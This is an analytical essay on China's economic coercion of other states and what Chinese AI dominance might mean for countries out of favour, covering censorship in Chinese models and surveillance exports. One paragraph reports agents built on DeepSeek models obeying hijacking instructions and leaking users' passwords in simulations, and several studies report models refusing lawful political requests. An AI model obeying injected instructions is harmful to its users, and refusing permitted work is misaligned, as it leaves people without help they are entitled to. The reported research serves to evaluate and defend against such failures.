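Australia elected a government in 2022 that was more polite to Beijing, and China lifted its restrictions one by one, the last at the end of 2024. Australia dropped two complaints at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it kept its laws against foreign interference, kept Huawei out of its 5G networks and stayed in AUKUS, the submarine pact it had signed with Britain and the United States during the dispute.

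### Lithuania's second thoughts

For years Lithuania looked like China's clearest failure to coerce another state. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", where other European capitals use "Taipei" to avoid implying that Taiwan is a country. China downgraded relations and deleted Lithuania from its customs system, so exporters couldn't fill in the forms. China bought only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports, so it also began blocking some German goods that contained Lithuanian parts. Lithuania kept the name, and in 2023 Reynolds and Goodman judged the dispute a defeat for China.

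That verdict may have been too early. Lithuania changed government in 2024, and in February 2026 its prime minister said the country had "jumped in front of a train and lost", according to The Straits Times' *China open to talks with Lithuania after apparent change in Taiwan stance*. In March, President Gitanas Nausėda still refused to reconsider the name of Taiwan's office in Vilnius, as Chin (2026) reported in *No renaming of Taiwan office*. By September, Lithuanian diplomats were offering Taiwan a visit by a deputy minister if it changed the name by 1 October, China's national day, according to UA.News' *Lithuania asks Taipei to rename Vilnius representation*. The Standard's *Lithuania threatens to revoke Taiwan office status to mend China ties* reports that on 26 November Nausėda said his government could act alone, and that a new prime minister said he was considering revoking the office's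 legal status. Taiwan says it has no plans to rename the office.

Chinese pressure is only part of the reason. Lithuanian politicians also complain that Taiwan promised a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, but that much less money arrived than they expected. Even so, China's punishment, which did little economic damage, has outlasted the government that chose to put up with it.

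### Japan since November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. China demanded that she retract the remark. Within two weeks it had advised its citizens not to visit Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. Taylor and Adkin (2025) reported in *China warns there is ‘no market’ for Japanese seafood exports* that Chinese travellers had made nearly 7.5 million visits to Japan in the first nine months of that year, more than travellers from any other country. In October 2026 arrivals from mainland China were still 47 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (2026).

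In January 2026 China went further and banned exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the Japanese military and to anyone who might strengthen it. A month later it cut off 20 named Japanese organisations, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put another 20 under closer scrutiny. Civilian manufacturers also ran short. In June, Chinese customs recorded no shipments to Japan of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium, which go into chips, magnets and heat-resistant coatings, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*.

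China had done something similar to Japan in 2010, after the Japanese coastguard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near the Senkaku islands, which both countries claim. Rare-earth shipments to Japan reportedly stopped, though Chinese officials denied any embargo, and resumed soon after Japan released the captain. This time the Chinese ambassador openly defended the export ban as "entirely legitimate, reasonable and lawful", according to The Independent's *More diplomatic and economic tensions surface between China, Japan*. China also continued to use older methods, with customs officers holding up shipments of sake that same week.

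Takaichi and Xi Jinping shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 but held no talks. A year into the dispute, she hadn't withdrawn her remarks and China hadn't lifted the export ban.

### How often pressure works

Researchers disagree about how many such disputes there have been, mostly because they count different things. *Measuring Chinese economic sanctions 1949–2020* (Zhang and Shanks, 2025) found 135 cases in which China imposed sanctions. More than 70 per cent of all the cases in its dataset were missing from earlier datasets. The Diplomat's *China's Post-2018 Economic Statecraft* (2025) reports a count of 67 from 2019 to 2024, which includes sanctions on individuals and companies. Ketian Zhang's *Just Do It* (2024) counted only 31 from 1990 to 2023, treating Norway's six-year dispute with China as a single case.

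By Ketian Zhang's count, China has used economic sanctions increasingly often, once in the 1990s, eight times in the 2000s, 14 times in the 2010s and eight times from 2020 to 2023. About 58 per cent of the cases concerned Taiwan or Tibet, and another 10 per cent concerned disputed territory. In 27 of the 31 cases, China imposed sanctions without admitting to them. When it closed its border with Mongolia in 2002 after a visit by the Dalai Lama, for example, it blamed "technical issues". In the other four, China openly threatened American companies that sold weapons to Taiwan but didn't carry out the threats.

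Ketian Zhang thinks China hides its sanctions mainly because of WTO rules. A country that openly bans banana imports over a disputed reef breaks those rules, and the exporting country can retaliate. If it instead says the bananas have insects in them, the exporting country has to prove otherwise.

Whether sanctions work depends on what counts as success. Reynolds and Goodman ask separately whether China got what it immediately demanded and whether the dispute helped or harmed its wider interests. The two answers differ for South Korea, because China won some promises about missile defence but pushed a large neighbour closer to the United States.

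| Country and start of dispute | Its economy as a share of China's | Immediate result for China | Wider result for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | 95% | Mixed | Loss |
| Norway, 2010 | 7% | Mixed | Mixed |
| Philippines, 2012 | 3% | Win | Mixed |
| South Korea, 2016 | 13% | Mixed | Loss |
| Mongolia, 2016 | 0.1% | Mixed win | Mixed win |
| Australia, 2017 | 10% | Loss | Loss |
| Canada, 2018 | 12% | Mixed | Loss |
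| Lithuania, 2021 | 0.4% | Loss | Loss |

Of the eight disputes Reynolds and Goodman studied, China got its way outright in one, or two if Mongolia counts. They chose the cases for variety, not at random, so this isn't a reliable success rate. They also left out pressure on private companies, which may give in more easily than governments do.

Chinese pressure worked best on two countries with weak economies or weak institutions. Mongolia was in recession when the Dalai Lama visited in 2016. China broke off talks on a loan and charged new fees at the border, and Mongolia soon expressed regret and said it wouldn't invite him back. The Diplomat's *China's Coercion Is Most Effective Against Poorer Countries* (2023) concludes from very few cases that poor states tend to submit. Pressure on richer countries often fades. According to The Diplomat (2023), one study found that countries whose leaders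 met the Dalai Lama saw their exports to China fall by as much as 17 per cent, but the effect lasted only about a year.

All these studies look at governments that defied China, so they miss the governments that decided not to. Suppose 100 governments would like to open a Taiwanese office, and 90 drop the idea after seeing what happened to Lithuania. China punishes the ten that go ahead, and eight of them refuse to back down. A researcher who studied only those ten disputes would find that China won two, though it got its way with 92 of the 100 governments.

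Some governments clearly do heed China's warnings, though nobody knows how many. Nineteen countries stayed away from Liu Xiaobo's Nobel ceremony at China's request. In *China's Use of Economic Punishment*, a commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Xue Gong argues that China punishes one country mainly to warn others. She thinks Beijing will accept lost trade and a worse reputation as long as other countries notice the punishment. Reynolds and Goodman are less sure that it deters anyone, since Canada and others banned Huawei from their networks after seeing how China had treated Australia.

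### Controlling a bottleneck

Until recently, China mostly punished countries by refusing to buy from them. That hurts farmers and miners, but they can usually find other buyers. Refusing to sell is much more powerful when nobody else can supply the same thing. China refines nearly all the world's rare earths and mines around 60 per cent of those used in magnets, and a new refinery takes years to build. After 2010, Japan spent more than a decade looking for other suppliers and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from over 90 per cent to roughly 60 per cent, but its factories still ran short in 2026.

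In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule applied to every country. Within weeks, Ford had to stop making one of its cars in Chicago for several days because it couldn't get magnets.

On 9 October 2025 China announced export rules that would also cover companies outside China. A company in Germany or Malaysia would have needed a Chinese licence to export its own products if they contained more than a tiny amount of Chinese rare earths, or if it had used Chinese refining technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a Romanian report. China would not have allowed any sales to foreign armed forces. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) gives the threshold as 0.1 per cent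 of a product's value, or ten cents' worth of Chinese material in a $100 magnet. The United States already had similar rules for products made with American technology.

China agreed with Washington to delay these rules for a year and has since extended the delay until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, but China still refuses to sell them to American military users, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The licences China introduced in April 2025 remain compulsory, and it could reimpose the suspended controls with a short announcement.

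This was a big change from 2023, when Reynolds and Goodman noted that China avoided punishing the United States and tended to punish smaller American allies instead. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) suggests that China's broader and more formal retaliation may have helped push Washington into negotiations. The Netherlands backed down faster. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China stopped exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in Chinese factories. Carmakers began to run out of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order to take control of the company within about seven weeks.

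Japan had less to bargain with than the United States, whose truce with China did not lift the Chinese export ban on Japan.

### Ships, soldiers and prisoners

In April 2012 the Philippine navy tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs that both countries claim. China sent ships and left Philippine bananas to rot in its ports. The two sides then agreed to de-escalate, but only the Philippine ships left, and China has controlled access to the shoal ever since. In 2016 an international tribunal in The Hague ruled largely in favour of the Philippines, but China ignored the ruling.

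China has used increasing force at sea, but has been careful about what kind. Its coastguard fires water cannon at Philippine boats and rams them. In June 2024 Chinese sailors with knives and axes boarded boats supplying a Philippine outpost, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The United States has promised to defend the Philippines against armed attack, which is presumably one reason the Chinese sailors weren't carrying guns. The Philippines had given American forces access to four more bases in 2023.

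This is the closest match to the imaginary dispute over the islands. China's bans on Philippine fruit ended, but it kept the shoal.

India is a much stronger opponent, with nuclear weapons and an army of more than a million. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border in the Himalayas, using clubs and stones because earlier agreements forbade the use of guns there. Twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and both countries kept tens of thousands of extra troops in the mountains for years. They agreed on new patrol arrangements in October 2024, but Indian soldiers still cannot patrol some places they used to. Trade between the two countries grew throughout.

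China has also locked up foreigners. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States. Within days, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It held them for more than 1,000 days and released them as soon as Meng was free to go home.

Some of China's targets abroad are private individuals. Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who sold gossipy books about Chinese leaders, disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand in 2015 and turned up in Chinese custody. A Chinese court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. After a Swedish minister presented a free-speech prize in his honour, the Chinese ambassador threatened to restrict trade. Freedom House, an American human rights group, counted more than 1,200 assaults, abductions and similar acts by 48 governments against people abroad between 2014 and 2024. It attributed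 about a fifth of them to China, more than to any other state. Even a government that accepted Beijing's whole position on Taiwan could find Chinese agents threatening its residents.

### Narrow aims or too little power

China may have been lenient with most of these countries because it didn't want much from them. Most of the disputes were about Taiwan, Tibet or territory, which Beijing has long said it won't compromise on. It usually lifted its restrictions once a government made some gesture, and it didn't try to overthrow any of the governments it punished. This fits David Kang's view of what China wants.

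China's use of military force also supports this view. In 1979, when China was one of the poorest countries in the world, it invaded Vietnam, and in 1988 it killed 64 Vietnamese sailors in a clash over a reef. It has not fought a war since, though its armed forces are now far stronger. Ketian Zhang's research, which Reynolds and Goodman cite, found that China used less military coercion and more economic coercion as its army improved.

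But the offences that China punishes are less clearly defined than this suggests. China had no stated rule against asking where covid came from when Australia did so. It also objected to Australian newspaper coverage, which was not government policy, and it punished Norway over a Nobel Peace Prize that the Norwegian government did not award. A country that wanted to stay out of trouble would have to guess what might offend Beijing next, and discourage its own journalists and prize committees from doing it.

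The other explanation for China's restraint is that doing more would have harmed China too much. Of the eight countries that Reynolds and Goodman studied, only Japan had an economy more than 13 per cent as large as China's. China spared Australian iron ore and South Korean components because it needed them. Once it controlled something that nobody else could supply, it used that control openly, even against the United States. Medeiros and Polk (2025) argue that American actions prompted China to develop such tools, but that it is now "very much in the game" of using its economic connections as weapons. *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, goes further and attributes this to China's "intrinsic character" as well as its response to American containment, though a claim about a country's character is hard to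 test.

Both explanations could be largely right, because they are about different things. China's demands have mostly been limited, and the cost to China explains a lot about how hard it pushed. If both are right, greater Chinese power would first bring harsher punishment for the same offences, as Japan has found since January 2026. China might also start punishing new offences, but that is much less certain.

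Lithuania may soon provide some evidence of whether the name of its Taiwanese office is China's main objection. If Lithuania forces the office to change its name and China then restores normal trade and sends an ambassador, that would suggest the name was what mattered. If China instead demands something else, it may want more than it has been asking for. A Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Lithuanian presidential aide calls on Taiwan region to rename office* has already said that a clever change of wording wouldn't be enough.

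A single case wouldn't settle much, though. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that China's aims are narrow or broad. They give China an 80 per cent chance of restoring relations after the name change if its aims are narrow, and a 50 per cent chance if they are broad. If China did restore relations, the probability that its aims are narrow would rise only from 50 per cent to:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

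China's demands are more revealing when it has nearly all the power and can apply pressure with almost no harm to itself. Export licences provide a test, because China could easily refuse them to a small country over something unrelated to Taiwan or territory, such as buying American AI instead of Chinese. The best example so far is Mongolia in 2016, which sold about four-fifths of its exports to China and had Russia as its only other neighbour. China could have demanded mines, military bases or a different government, but it asked Mongolia to keep the Dalai Lama out.

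## What Chinese AI dominance would mean for states out of favour

A state in dispute with China needs to know what would satisfy Beijing, as well as how strong China might become. Mongolia could end its dispute by promising not to invite the Dalai Lama again, but Taiwan has no comparably small concession to offer, because Beijing objects to Taiwan governing itself.

### Four kinds of quarrel

China claims territory that other governments hold, including all of Taiwan, the Senkaku islands held by Japan, reefs off the Philippines and Vietnam, and most of the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh, where more than a million people live. These governments can't end the dispute by apologising. China has often left such claims alone for decades, but a much stronger China could take the territory.

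Beijing dislikes the alliances that countries such as Australia and South Korea have with the United States, but has come to tolerate them. South Korea kept both its alliance and its American missile radar, and recovered its trade by promising not to go further. An alliance protects a country only while the United States is able and willing to fight for it. If Chinese AI ended that protection, the ally would still face years of Chinese resentment.

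India worries Beijing mainly because of its size. It has more than 1.4 billion people, nuclear weapons and its own ambitions in Asia, so it is hard to coerce today. But a dominant China might fear that India would eventually catch up, as Rome feared Carthage, and no Indian gesture would remove that fear. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had about 180 warheads in January 2025. If 5 per cent of them survived a first strike and 10 per cent of the survivors got through missile defences, an average of 0.9 warheads would reach China (180 × 0.05 × 0.10), so India could lose its deterrent long before Russia did.

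Norway and Lithuania each offended China over a single political issue. Of the states out of favour, they have the best prospects because they are far from China and hold nothing it claims. A government in this position can usually reverse what it did, although Beijing decides whether that is enough.

Japan belongs to several of these groups. It is an American ally, it holds islands that China claims, and its prime minister made a remark about Taiwan that China considers unacceptable. Even if Japan settled the dispute over the remark, the alliance and the territorial claim would remain.

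### From losing a service to losing a country

China could punish states out of favour with anything from a cancelled contract to annexation. These punishments require different capabilities, and most don't require China to dominate the world.

| What China might do | What it would need | Which Chinese position would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off AI services | Customers who can't quickly switch to another supplier | Leading supplier |
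| Supply AI on political conditions | The same, and a way to check that customers comply | Leading supplier |
| Dictate foreign policy | The ability to do serious harm that no other power will prevent | Near-parity with the United States, if the target is nearby or has weak allies |
| Interfere in domestic politics | Hackers, money, propaganda and local helpers | Any of them for an attempt, but reliable success might take a decisive advantage |
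| Replace the government | Overwhelming force or powerful local allies, and nobody coming to the rescue | Near-parity against an isolated neighbour, otherwise a decisive advantage |
| Absorb the country | The same, and enough loyal police and officials to govern people who don't want to be Chinese citizens | A decisive advantage, unless the United States chose to stay out |

China could skip steps in the table. For example, it could try to absorb Taiwan, which hardly depends on Chinese AI, without first cutting off any services. China's ability to take a step also doesn't show that it wants to.

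Tests of Chinese models and counts of surveillance technology sales provide some evidence about AI services, the political conditions attached to them, and how governments that buy them use them at home. There is no comparable evidence about AI being used to dictate foreign policy, replace governments or absorb countries. Predictions about those uses must rely on Beijing's laws and promises, what it has done with older tools, and what other strong states have done.

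### Access and its price

China can't do much harm today by refusing to sell its AI models, because the best American models are better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of two months. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but it committed to its tests in advance, and Epoch AI estimates a similar gap.

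A country that China cut off could therefore buy a better model from an American company, though perhaps at a higher price. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests. The threat of being cut off would be more serious if the country relied on Chinese data centres, or if China's lead were so large that no other supplier's models could protect the country's networks.

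China could instead offer its AI to a government on conditions, such as its prime minister withdrawing a remark about Taiwan. It has put political conditions on rare earth exports, tourism and salmon imports but not, as far as is publicly known, on AI. Some political constraints are already built into the models. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines national unity. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration China requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

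In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek refusing about 36 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 per cent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Liu's Nobel Peace Prize had damaged Norway's relations with China for six years.

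The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering questions. The Chinese model that refused least often predated the rules, which took effect in August 2023. Both facts suggest the rules cause much of the censorship, though Pan and Xu warn that a comparison like theirs can't prove it.

For other countries, it matters whether the censorship affects their own politics or only discussion of China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested this with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four leading Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests about China and 24 per cent of those about a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't help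 with the same petition in a Chinese one. Four American models refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy.

So a Norwegian who wanted to organise a petition about Norwegian schools would usually get help from a Chinese model, though less reliably than from an American one. The model might not help someone in Taipei if it treated Taiwan as part of China, but this is a guess, because the experiment compared Chinese cities with foreign and invented ones. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six Chinese models it tested failed a quiz on Taiwan's sovereignty, and two got every answer wrong in both Chinese and English. But the quiz had only ten questions, and its designers had to decide which answers to a political dispute were correct.

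The language of the question also makes a large difference. In late 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of a set of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An Argentine ministry might hardly notice the censorship, whereas Mandarin speakers in Taiwan would encounter the most.

A government can remove some of this by running a model itself, but would have to check the result. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's R1 gave unusual answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, while a copy hosted by Amazon did not. But China Media Project's *DeepSeek’s Democratic Deficit* reports that even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek repeat official claims about Taiwan. The findings may differ because the copies tested or the questions asked were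 different.

Buying American models wouldn't completely avoid Chinese state influence either. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, found that state-controlled media affects models through the text they learn from. When the researchers asked the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus (Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Fortune). There is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated either model.

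All of this is much milder than losing an independent foreign policy. A tax office can work well with a model that won't discuss Liu Xiaobo, but security may be a more practical concern. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent out users' passwords. A government that ran its offices on such agents would be exposed to any competent hacker, including China's. Those DeepSeek models are now old, and their successors may be safer.

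### Surveillance for sale

Other governments can buy the tools China uses to watch its own citizens. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. They started with a Carnegie Endowment list of sources, then searched company websites and news reports, and had people check each deal. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales, more than any other country's, and American companies made 215.

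Among the hundred largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy had made 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States. The average mature democracy had made 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States. China's sales of robots and other advanced technology were not similarly skewed towards autocracies.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Their purchases hadn't been rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted them. Around the same time, their elections tended to become less fair, a decline not seen in mature democracies that bought the technology. The technology may not have caused the decline, since a frightened government might buy it and harass the opposition for the same reason.

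The count includes only announced deals, and Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5 per cent of them. It also stops in 2021, before either chatbots or agents that could read a whole country's messages were widely available.

Lithuania's government is unlikely to order a Chinese surveillance system while it is quarrelling with Beijing. But if China ever helped a friendlier faction take power in a country out of favour, that faction could buy such a system to keep itself in power. This scenario goes beyond the study, which is about governments choosing to buy from China. The study does show that China already sells these systems to other governments, so a pro-Chinese government wouldn't have to build a police state by itself. Beijing might then control the country without sending soldiers.

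### Taiwan

Taiwan has about 23 million people, an elected government and an army. On 12 November 2026 Xi Jinping again offered it "one country, two systems", a form of autonomy under Chinese sovereignty. He didn't mention force, but Taiwan detected 29 Chinese military aircraft on a patrol around the island that began the same day. No major Taiwanese party supports the offer, according to *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026).

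Later that month Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses the island's separate identity, won 10 of 22 local contests, twice as many as in 2022, according to *China insists on ‘reunification’ after Taiwan governing party’s poll gains* (2026). Xinhua's *Mainland says changes in Taiwan political landscape cannot derail China's reunification* (2026) reports that on 2 December a Chinese spokeswoman said Beijing respected Taiwan's social system and way of life but would never let anyone use "so-called 'democracy'" as a pretext for splitting the country.

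The two halves of that statement are hard to reconcile. The DPP has won Taiwan's last three presidential elections, and Beijing calls the current president, Lai Ching-te, a separatist. In 2024 China published legal guidelines that allow its courts to sentence the most serious "Taiwan independence" offenders to death. If Taiwan's way of life still included free elections, voters would sometimes elect people Beijing considers separatists, and Beijing would have to tolerate them or stop them from standing.

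China's terms for Taiwan have also become less generous. Its official policy papers of 1993 and 2000 promised not to station troops or officials there after unification, but the 2022 paper dropped that promise.

Beijing has never ruled out using force against Taiwan. A Chinese law of 2005 allows "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if something happens that would bring about secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". China would decide for itself whether they were exhausted, so Taiwan can't be sure that holding off from declaring independence would prevent an attack.

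If China were only the world's leading supplier of AI, Taiwan's position would hardly change. Chinese near-parity with the United States would be more dangerous, because Washington might hesitate to fight an equal. But an invasion fleet would still have to cross a strait at least 130 kilometres wide, and AI also makes cheap drones better at sinking ships. A decisive advantage could let China take Taiwan without a landing. If China could blind Taiwan's army and keep the Americans away, the government in Taipei might have to negotiate a surrender, and much would then depend on whether Beijing kept its promises.

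### Hong Kong's fifty years

Hong Kong is the best test of such promises. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised the city a high degree of autonomy and an unchanged way of life for 50 years from 1997. For more than two decades the city kept independent courts, a lively press and a vocal opposition, although Beijing never let it elect its leader freely.

After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, bypassing the city's legislature. The newspaper Apple Daily closed a year later, after police had arrested its editors and frozen its money. Beijing cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90 and set up a committee to vet every candidate. In 2024 a court sentenced 45 opposition figures to prison terms of four to ten years for their part in an unofficial primary election.

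Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes and a separate customs territory, and foreign companies still use its courts. China has mostly kept the promises that were useful to it and broken those that allowed people to organise against it. It also had less to lose by breaking them as Hong Kong's economy shrank relative to mainland China's, from about 18 per cent of its size in 1997 to less than 3 per cent by 2020. The protests were the immediate cause of the crackdown, but Beijing might have hesitated longer if it had still needed the city as much.

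Taiwan could ask for more than Hong Kong got, because it has an army and Beijing would like to avoid a war. But nobody could enforce the agreement once Taiwan had disarmed. Hong Kong at least had the protection of a treaty between China and Britain, and even then Britain could only protest when China broke it.

If China gained a decisive AI advantage, my best forecast is that most people in Taiwan would keep their homes, jobs and savings, but the DPP would disappear and some of its leaders would go to prison. This forecast relies heavily on what happened in Hong Kong. Taiwan might be treated worse, because its people have chosen their own presidents since 1996 and Beijing would have far more to suppress.

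### Japan, one demand at a time

The outcome for Japan is harder to predict, because China wants several things from it but has no claim to most of its territory. If China became the leading supplier of AI, it could refuse to sell its models to Japanese companies, as it now refuses to sell rare earths to the Japanese military. This would be only a nuisance as long as American models were as good or better. If Chinese models were clearly the best, Japanese carmakers would fall behind foreign rivals that could buy them, and would probably urge their government to settle with China.

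To settle the dispute, China would probably require the retraction it has demanded since November 2025. Japan could retract the statement quickly, but a future prime minister could repeat it. China might therefore ask for something more lasting, such as a promise that American forces wouldn't use their Japanese bases to defend Taiwan. About 54,000 American troops are stationed in Japan, so such a promise would largely decide its foreign policy. If China had only near-parity in AI, it could press for the promise, but Japan could refuse as long as it trusted American protection. Japan probably couldn't refuse if China had a decisive advantage.

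Finland's experience in the Cold War shows how a demand about foreign policy can spread into domestic politics. After losing two wars to the Soviet Union, Finland stayed out of Western alliances and kept its elections, free markets and army. But when a coalition Moscow disliked took office in 1958, Moscow withdrew its ambassador and halted trade talks, and the coalition collapsed within months. In 1961, during another crisis with Moscow, the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen gave up his campaign. Kekkonen stayed in office until 1982. Finnish politicians learned which governments the Soviet Union would accept, so it had no need to invade.

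Japan could end up in a position similar to Finland's during the Cold War. Its voters would still choose a government, but parties might avoid leaders Beijing disliked, and newspapers might avoid stories that could bring trouble. AI could let China follow Japanese politics in far more detail than Moscow followed Finland's, and object earlier. Beijing's complaints about the Australian press suggest that it might do so. This forecast is based on the Soviet case and Beijing's list of grievances against Australia, and no Chinese document sets out such a plan for Japan.

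Annexation seems very unlikely for most of Japan, even if China had a decisive advantage, since Beijing has never claimed it. China would probably take the uninhabited Senkakus, but whether it would take Okinawa is less certain. In 2013 the Party's main newspaper published an article calling the status of Okinawa's island chain unresolved, although the Chinese government has never formally claimed it. Australia, which has no territorial dispute with China, could expect pressure over its alliance with the United States and its press, but would have less reason to fear losing territory.

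### Reasons to expect milder treatment

Chinese officials have promised for decades not to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and Beijing hasn't tried to overthrow the governments it has punished since 2010, which is real evidence of restraint. But the policy has changed before. Under Mao, China armed communist rebels in Burma and let Malayan communists broadcast from Hunan. It gave up such efforts around 1980, when it wanted trade and good relations with its neighbours. A dominant China might want those less. Non-interference, which has never covered Taiwan, would also do little to protect a country if Beijing didn't regard that country's newspapers or alliances as internal affairs.

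Occupying a country also takes many troops. James Quinlivan of RAND suggested in 1995 that an occupier facing serious resistance needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, occupying Taiwan would take 460,000 and occupying Japan nearly 2.5 million, more than China's entire active armed forces. If robots did 99 per cent of the work, occupying Japan would take about 25,000 people. The need for so many troops protects Japan today but might not protect it from a China with a decisive advantage. A stronger reason for China not to occupy Japan would be that it could get most of what it wanted by threats.

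A dominant China would get more from other states if they cooperated willingly than if they acted out of fear, particularly if they make things that nobody else can. Taiwan's chip factories depend on thousands of experienced engineers, who could leave, work slowly or sabotage machines. That gives Beijing a reason to treat the engineers well, at least until AI can do their jobs, but not much reason to be kind to Taiwan's elected leaders. More than 150,000 people, many of them well educated, have moved from Hong Kong to Britain since 2021, and Beijing hasn't reversed the crackdown to bring them back.

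A government that feels secure may still keep up repression if it sees peace as proof that repression works. This is a problem for the most hopeful argument, that a ruler who feels secure has less need for repression. Hong Kong's police made only a few hundred national security arrests in the law's first five years, in a city of more than seven million, partly because the opposition had closed its parties, unions and newspapers. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government says there has been no terrorist attack since early 2017, yet it detained perhaps a million or more people, most of them Uyghurs, in the years that followed. Officials credit the detentions for the calm.

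Automated censorship could also stay strict after the ruler relaxed. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that the Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, although earlier research had found that China's human censors often let such criticism through. When the researchers asked the models to classify these requests, three of the four correctly labelled about 95 per cent as criticism that did not try to organise anyone. One possible reason for the refusals is that a company risks punishment for allowing too much and gains little by allowing more. If that is right, Chinese companies' models could still refuse to help people in Taipei write a complaint even if Beijing felt secure in its control there.

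## Whether Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance

Forecasts like these persuade many people that the United States should stay ahead in AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. One power will dominate the world through AI.
2. That power's political system will shape how it treats everyone else.
3. American institutions restrain rulers better than Chinese ones do.

If all three are true, they conclude, it is better for everyone that the United States should lead.

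The first premise may be false, because better AI may not overcome nuclear weapons and the American lead is a matter of months. It can also make the choice look starker than it is. In April 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked whether anyone had justified preferring American AGI. One reply was that people rarely choose between American and Chinese AGI. An official deciding whether to tighten chip controls might instead be choosing whether Chinese AGI arrives three to six months after American AGI or six to twelve months after. Supporters of the controls would then have to explain what a few extra months would achieve.

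### A coalition of democracies

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the best-known plan for an American-led order. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he ranked the entities he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He put democracies with advanced AI second, because their governments might turn it on their own people, and he thought some safeguards against this were already eroding.

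In June 2026 Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny them to adversaries, and use AI to defend each other. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, such as giving judges an off-switch for autonomous weapons. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. He wanted membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear.

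This would be hegemony, and a fairly mild form of it for members. A government that Washington disliked might find it harsher, because joining could require it to change how it ruled at home, though that change might be good for its citizens. Some of the safeguards would also not protect outsiders. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, but he accepts that democracies may need them against foreign adversaries, and a country out of favour in Washington could be treated as one.

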